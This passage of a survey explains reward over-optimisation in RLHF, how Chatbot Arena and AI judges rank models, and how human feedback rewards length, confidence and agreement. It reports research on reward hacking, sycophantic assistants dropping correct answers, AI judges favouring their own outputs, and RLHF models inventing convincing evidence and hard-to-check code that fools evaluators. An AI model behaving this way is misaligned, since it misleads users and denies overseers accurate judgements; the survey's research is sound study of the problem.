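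*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among finished outputs.

### Early stopping and KL limits

Developers could avoid the problem by stopping at the peak, but the proxy score keeps rising past it, so they must either check outputs independently during training or set a limit in advance. A cautious limit can make the final policy worse. In one simulation in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), eliminating over-optimisation of a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's final gold score.

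A better-informed limit would depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate ceiling on the improvement that any method can achieve:

gain ≈ S × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

S is the standard deviation of true quality among responses, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that would suitably answer a given request. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the ceiling. If K is smaller, the policy stops changing before it has used all the information in the comparisons. If K is larger, the policy can keep changing after that information runs out, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

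Nobody knows p in practice, so the formula can't give the limit, but it shows how the limit should grow. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only log 10, or about 2.3. The ceiling also grows very slowly. The square root of log M rises by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55, when the number of comparisons increases 500 times, from 600 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gold score each could achieve by selecting from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't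 distinguish between the two logarithmic curves. For the larger proxies, the results favour the square root of log M when the labels contain no noise. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human judgements or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL limit restricts how often a policy can produce outputs that were originally rare, but not how much the reward model can overrate one of them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make the limit useless when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so enormous ones are almost impossible.

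Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million outputs. If a policy produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 10 points. The KL divergence is approximately 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001), which is less than 0.1. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, its reward again rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is below 0.0002. With ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, without its true quality necessarily improving.

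Light-tailed errors make this impossible, because a limit on KL divergence then also limits the average reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise indefinitely. The gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell instead, which suggests that the errors there were related to the kind of output, as in the example of length.

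The researchers examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. On text written by a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were close to a normal distribution. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This makes the catastrophic case unlikely for these two models, although a future reward source could have heavier tails. An upper bound on the reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

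### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a developer can distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. To combine the scores, they tried taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

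Suppose the five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give a second response 2.5. Averaging favours the first response, 3 to 2.5, so one badly mistaken model can still decide the outcome. Taking the lowest score favours the second, 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average, the weight Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n, also favours the second, 2.5 to 1, because the first response's scores have a variance of 4.

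The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and drew up to 12,500 responses per request. All three methods improved the final gold score by up to 30% over a single reward model, and the improvement reached about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented any visible over-optimisation, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and this caused no notable loss of performance.

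Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that uses less compute by having one network produce three scores. This method reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

Results with human comparisons were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, starting from five separately pretrained language models. On data similar to their training data, reward models of the same size had almost identical accuracy. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Combining five reward models with separate pretraining therefore worked better than combining five with shared pretraining. When each method was used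 to choose summaries from 64 candidates, the summaries chosen with separate pretraining beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Some errors were common to all the reward models. In the comparisons used to train the helpfulness models, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning on the combined score, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the policy was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be false. Comparing reward models can't expose a mistake they all make, and models trained on the same data often extrapolate from it in the same way.

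The choice of evaluator affects how much over-optimisation researchers detect. Eisenstein and colleagues first judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the one they were optimising. When they used a language model that had not been trained on that data, they found more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

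New comparisons of the policy's latest outputs can correct an error that all the existing reward models share. Anthropic had updated its assistant this way every week. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much it would help to divide training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in the rounds add up, the gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the earlier example, with b at 0.4 and d at 4.48, four rounds would raise the score from 1.79 to about 4.28.

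Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original supervised model each round stayed above zero even at large KL divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

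The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the policy in each round was the safest choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead, as the 2022 estimate assumes, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. New comparisons can correct the reward model but may not repair a policy that has already lost most of the variety in its outputs.

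### Do tests of reward models predict better policies?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks the same way people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the usual tests use a fixed set of outputs, while in training the reward model scores whatever the current policy generates.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that, among DPO models of a given size, those whose implied rewards matched people's choices more often did not write better summaries.

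*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that reason about responses before judging them. The two had comparable scores on three standard tests. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on a combined measure of general ability, science, programming and instruction following.

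In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, the size of the reward model mattered more than small differences in test scores. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition test, though programming results differed by less than 1%.

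How well a test predicts results also depends on how the developer will use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test covering many subjects, was a good guide to performance in best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy on the test was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared the ranking of reward models on a test with the ranking of the policies they produced. The correlation for its own test was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Two older datasets adapted for the same purpose scored between 0.03 and 0.14.

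*RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers who plan to use reinforcement learning to copy how the highest-scoring reward model was trained and build their own version within their own training set-up, rather than download the model itself.

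## 2023 onwards: ranking chatbots by public vote and by AI judge

Reward models helped a developer compare versions of its own assistant, but did not help anyone choose between assistants from different companies. That choice became harder after ChatGPT's success, as new open models came out every week. In April 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities launched Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called Arena, to rank these models.

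### The case against fixed tests

In their launch post, Chiang and colleagues based their case on open-ended requests, which existing collections of academic tests could not evaluate well.

The group had already used GPT-4 instead of human judges to evaluate Vicuna, a chatbot it had built on Meta's LLaMA model. GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers. This showed how often one model beat another, but offered no good way to keep adding models. A lasting ranking had to place each new model after fairly few trials and put all the models in a single order, even though nobody could collect enough votes on every pair.

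The group's 2024 paper added a second argument, that test questions leak into training data. Published questions end up on web pages, which developers use to train models. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a 1,000-question test without having seen the questions, but its training text included 200 of them with their answers. If it has memorised those, it gets all 200 right, plus 60% of the other 800, and scores 68%. Someone who can't inspect the training data can't tell that eight of those points came from memory. When users write their own requests, a developer can't know them in advance, although it can still train on similar ones.

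### How the voting works

A user types any request. The site sends it to two models and shows their replies side by side without naming the models. She can vote at once or keep chatting with both until she has a preference. If she can't choose, she can press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. Arena's *How It Works* describes the same basic steps today.

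The founders did not suggest questions, because they wanted varied requests that reflected real use. They also discarded conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name, since a chatbot can reveal its identity in its answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that users cast after learning the models' names don't affect the ranking.

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, set rules for the public ranking (LMSYS, 2024). It would list a model only if outsiders could download it or use it through an API or other service. A listed model had to stay on the site for at least two weeks. Developers could also test unreleased models there under codenames, a practice that later caused a dispute.

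### From chess ratings to a single fit

The site first used chess-style Elo ratings, which change after every vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K controls how much each result changes the ratings.

Suppose K is 32, two models start at 1,000, and each wins one of two votes. The model that wins first rises to 1,016 while the other falls to 984. The leader now has an expected result of 0.55, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses the second vote. It finishes at 998.5 and its opponent at 1,001.5. Reversing the order of the votes would swap the final ratings. Counting recent games more makes sense when a chess player is improving, but a model whose version never changes is equally good in every vote.

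By the time of the 2024 paper, the site had switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, so the order of the votes no longer affected the rankings. Chiang and colleagues made the change because it gives better statistical estimates.

The ranking method also adjusted for how often the site showed each pair of models. If one pair was ten times as likely to appear as another, each vote on it counted a tenth as much. The resulting scores estimate the ranking that would emerge if every pair were equally likely to appear.

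Each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for luck in which votes came in. The method for calculating these intervals doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to fit the votes exactly. A chatbot's rank is one plus the number of chatbots whose entire interval lies above its own, so several can share first place.

In the first week, the group mostly paired models it expected to make strong match-ups, then switched to choosing pairs at random. The 2024 paper describes a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. If two pairs are equally unpredictable, and one has 100 votes and the other 400, the site is about eight times as likely to show the first. In a simulation based on past votes, this rule reduced the number of votes needed to estimate the win rates of individual pairs from 6,800 to 4,400. For the overall scores, the number fell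 only from 17,200 to 16,400. Arena has since said it also shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

### What the early votes showed

By January 2024 the site had collected 243,329 votes from about 90,000 users on 50 models. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues used a program to sort the requests by topic. It produced 600 groups, including poetry, programming and medical questions, and the largest contained only 1% of the requests.

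The mix of topics users ask about affects the ranking. In one test, an AI judge compared GPT-4's replies with those of Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A site whose users mostly asked for film recommendations would have ranked the two models almost equally.

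Arena's requests were varied, but they may still have differed from what most people or businesses ask. The founders expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and recognised that chatting on a website might not resemble professional use. The average conversation lasted only 1.3 exchanges, so most votes judged a single reply and left out the back-and-forth of ordinary conversation, as fixed tests had.

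To check the quality of the votes, the group took 160 random battles in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up facts. GPT-4 also judged the replies. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

| Judges | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
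|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 and voters | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and expert 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and expert 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But these figures overstate the quality of the votes, because nearly everyone usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. Against Llama-2-13b, voters chose it 81% of the time and expert 1 chose it 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two judges with those preferences would agree in about 75% of battles even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The actual rate was 72.8%. The other three rates for voters and experts are about 5 to 12 points higher than would be expected from this kind of chance agreement.

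The check therefore shows that voters as a group could identify a clearly better model, but it is weaker evidence that they could separate two models of similar quality. The researchers attributed most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Such mistakes can shrink a good model's lead. Experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 83% to 89% of battles, depending on the opponent and the expert, while voters preferred it in 76% to 81%.

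### From research project to business

The site, later called LMArena, reported 4,700 votes after its first week and about 53,000 after three months. By June 2026 users had submitted more than 10 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena now sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' feedback, and by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

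Reuters reported a $1.7 billion valuation for Arena in January 2026. By October it had reached $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena says tens of millions of people visit each month.

### What a 27-point lead means

The Chinese technology site IT之家 also publishes a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. The table below gives some of the text scores for the week ending 6 September 2026, from its *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Prices are per million tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge, with the user's input first and the model's output second. The last column is calculated from the scores.

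| Place | Model | Score | Price | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | $10 / $50 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | $5 / $25 | 50.3% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | $1.25 / $4.25 | 52.2% |
| 22 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 1480 ± 6 | $2 / $6 | 53.9% |

The leader is 27 points ahead of the model in 22nd place, which gives:

P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−27/400)) ≈ 0.54

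The leader would be expected to get about 54 of every 100 votes that picked a winner between these two. Their confidence intervals are far apart, so their order is unlikely to be due to luck in the voting. The order of the top two models is much less certain, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

Places in the list can also mislead because a model with fewer votes can rank above another with the same score. Two models that week both scored 1494, but the first had fewer votes and a wider margin, 9 points rather than 4. Under the ranking rule in the 2024 paper, that wider margin would let the first share first place, while the second would be third.

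The leader's 27-point advantage means that Arena's users would prefer its reply slightly more often, though they would still prefer Qwen 3.8 Max's reply 46 times in 100. It does not show a buyer that the leader is much better or worth the extra cost. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 6 cents with the leader, seven and a half times the 0.8 cents it costs with Qwen 3.8 Max.

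The order can also reverse for a particular task. In the same week's ranking for front-end development, which means building the part of a website or app that users see, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 1670 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1629. At those scores, Qwen would be expected to win about 56% of the votes between them.

A buyer could test both models on her own requests, but detecting a 54% win rate takes many comparisons. With 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 4 points takes about 600 requests. A small trial could still reveal a large difference on her own work, and that might matter more to her than a small average difference on other people's.

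### AI judges in place of voters

An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades outputs in place of a person. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five of them from four companies, along with nine ways of reducing their biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 71%, at about $0.001 per judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method, at about $0.015. At these prices, 10,000 judgements cost between $10 and $150. In early 2024, Arena needed five to ten days to collect that many votes.

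Two tests introduced in 2023, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use GPT-4 to judge replies to a fixed set of requests. They can grade open-ended writing without an answer key, but the requests can still leak into training data. A later version of AlpacaEval corrects for length because GPT-4 tended to rate longer replies higher.

In the 2024 Arena check, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters did. It showed no obvious bias towards GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model. It chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b in 79% of battles, less often than the voters or the experts did.

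AI judges can also use voters' requests. Chiang and colleagues selected challenging requests from the site and had GPT-4 judge the replies. This test showed a larger gap between the leading commercial models and the best open ones than MT-Bench did. GPT-4 judged both tests, so the improvement came from better questions.

### Do AI judges favour their own replies?

Other experiments did find that models favour their own writing. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* showed that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could, to some extent, tell their own texts from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to change this ability, the ones that recognised their own texts better also favoured them more.

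But a strong model may prefer its own reply because that reply is better. To account for this, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with human ratings of the same outputs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified.

Arena made a similar comparison with people's choices in September 2026 and found that AI judges preferred their own replies 70% more often than people did. For example, if people chose a model's reply in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as a judge with this average bias would choose it in 68%. But voters on Arena sometimes miss factual errors, so a judge that prefers its own accurate reply to a more appealing but false one would also raise this figure.

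A study of 20 models in April 2026 tested whether AI judges favour their own replies by pairing replies with nearly equal quality scores, so that a judge had little other reason to prefer its own. More capable models often had a larger bias, including several that were very good at recognising quality in general. The method is cheap to repeat because it needs no human ratings, but the replies are nearly equal only according to automatic scores.

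Tasks with known answers give the best evidence that a model can be justified in preferring its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models judged answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Models that solved more problems were better judges. On one set of mathematics problems, when Llama-3-70B preferred its own answer, that answer was the better one about 95% of the time.

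In the same experiments, when strong models were wrong, they preferred their own answer more often than weaker models did. A strong judge may therefore be right nearly all the time and still be poor at catching its own mistakes.

Even this may not show that a judge favours its own answers because they are its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the measured bias comes from judges failing on questions they had answered wrongly. A model that made an algebra mistake may, as a judge, prefer its own answer to a correct one, but it might just as readily have chosen another model's answer with the same mistake. A judge shows self-preference only if it chooses wrong answers more often when they are its own.

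If an AI judge can't solve the problem, the developer needs a better judge or an answer key, but if it is biased towards its own answers, a different judge of the same ability would help. Either way, a model's high rating of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. A letter of condolence has no known answer to check against, so evaluators have to rely on human judgements, despite their faults.

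Choosing a different model as judge may not be enough either. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge. If a developer trained a small model on the outputs of one company's model and then used another of that company's models as judge, the small model would have an advantage even though it never judged itself. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google, in its guidance on auditing AI judges, also warns that they may favour related models.

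Researchers have also proposed correcting each judge's scores using the consensus of several judges. This can reduce one model's bias, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Similarly, combining reward models did not stop policies from writing too many lists.

### AutoEval: a reward model that votes

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a different substitute for voters that ranks new models with a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. It can rank a model in under an hour, whereas human votes take days to accumulate.

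Arena takes real requests and replies from its live comparisons. For each request, it keeps one of the two replies and has the new model replace the other. The reward model then scores both replies and divides a vote between them by the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reply that scores 1 point higher gets 0.73 of the vote. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and calculates the ranking as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

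Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rank models released later. The correlation between this ranking and the one based on human votes was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better model over 90% of the time when the two scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. A 10-point lead is small, equivalent to winning about 51.4% of votes. AutoEval can detect such small differences because they become visible over many replies, even if the reward model often misjudges a single one.

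The text reward model also predicted people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models did as judges. It doesn't write replies, so it can't favour its own, and it was trained directly on the kind of choices it is meant to predict. But those choices include voters' mistakes, and what voters want changes over time, so Arena has to balance many old votes against fewer recent ones.

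Software is harder to judge because a program may look right but fail when someone uses it. In November 2026, Arena reported on AI judges that use an application before assessing it. Using their verdicts as a training reward raised a model's Arena score by 50 points, enough to win about 57% of votes against a model with the original score.

AutoEval also exposes the public ranking to the risk of over-optimisation. Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers, who could train their own reward models on it. A chatbot trained against such a model might learn to exploit errors that AutoEval's reward model shares, and AutoEval would then overrate the chatbot. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that a larger reward model missed some over-optimisation for this reason when it was trained on the same human data as the model being exploited. New human votes can expose such errors, and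 Arena updates each AutoEval score once it has enough votes.

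## 2023 onwards: what people's choices reward besides quality

New human votes can correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences wrongly, but they help much less when people choose the worse answer. If a chatbot gives confident, false advice about inheritance tax and labellers believe it, another round of comparisons will reinforce that advice.

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether people reward length, a confident tone and agreement with the user even when the answer is worse. A worse answer here is one that people would reject if they checked it carefully. Disagreement between groups is a separate problem, because careful people can still want different things.

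### Longer answers

Researchers had known since 2020 that RLHF tends to make outputs longer. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. WebGPT contains labellers' choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with users' upvotes in place of choices. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply in each pair.

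The researchers sorted the outputs into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group. On WebGPT, training raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost the whole gain came from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. AI judges compared the resulting model's outputs with those of the supervised model that training had started from.

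| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after RLHF | Wins after training for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that scored answers only by length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Any bias towards long answers among the AI judges doesn't fully explain this result. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer on average than those from the model trained for length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so the answers had to become more descriptive.

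People were only partly responsible for the bias towards longer answers. WebGPT's labellers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, a mild preference that may be reasonable if longer answers contain more information. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

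Removing the length bias was difficult. When the researchers balanced WebGPT's comparisons for length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148 and AI judges preferred the shorter ones 57% of the time. The Nemotron-Cascade report of 2025 also points to the reward model as the main cause, since response length was much more stable with a larger one.

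### Confident mistakes

A confident tone misleads people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors in the same responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single rating can hide them.

The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing crowdworkers these instructions. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

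| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample had only about 60 responses per instruction, so the differences between their three figures could be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

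People's general impression of a response also affected how they judged its accuracy. When crowdworkers saw a response written for a different request, they marked it as factually wrong more often, although its truth did not depend on the request.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't show which caused the other, because a good answer may also sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence about RLHF, since the models differed in many other ways. Arena's 2026 audit of newer models, described below, found that votes were a poor guide to factual accuracy, but it did not measure tone.

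### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

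Developers had trained all five on human feedback, which made feedback a possible cause but did not prove it. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

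P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature affects the choice. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also helped a response win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so people's preference for agreement was modest, but training can greatly amplify it. A feature that raises the chance from 50% to 56% has an α of about 0.24. If a reward model learned this α as a difference in score, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable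 response by more than 100.

The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned to score helpfulness from human choices. They wrote 266 requests in which a user stated a common misconception, and compared truthful replies with persuasive ones that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

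More human feedback could correct this only if people reliably chose the truth. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each reply that agreed with a user's false belief with a correction that explained the error. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for difficult misconceptions. Since the false beliefs were not their own, they had no reason to feel flattered, and the test measured whether a persuasive falsehood could deceive them.

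Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made repeating the user's mistake less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be its only cause.

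Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether 13 saved versions of models from five families gave up correct answers when the user objected. This behaviour was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, and present in every version with further training. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The result shows that further training introduces the behaviour, but not that preference comparisons alone are responsible, because further training also includes imitation of example answers.

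### Can RLHF teach a model to mislead people?

A model trained for approval might become better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

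For the stories, the researchers used two reward models in separate experiments, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, and this reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as closely as two people agreed with each other.

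The researchers then hired 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question, and students had ten minutes per program, which they could run. The researchers paid bonuses for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in outputs people judged correct | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
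|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the story models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

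Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could only make its arguments more persuasive.

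Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Arena votes with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

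Wen and colleagues defended their choices in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also shorten their inputs and that real judges often lack time to read a long source. But their original paper had described neither restriction and had presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

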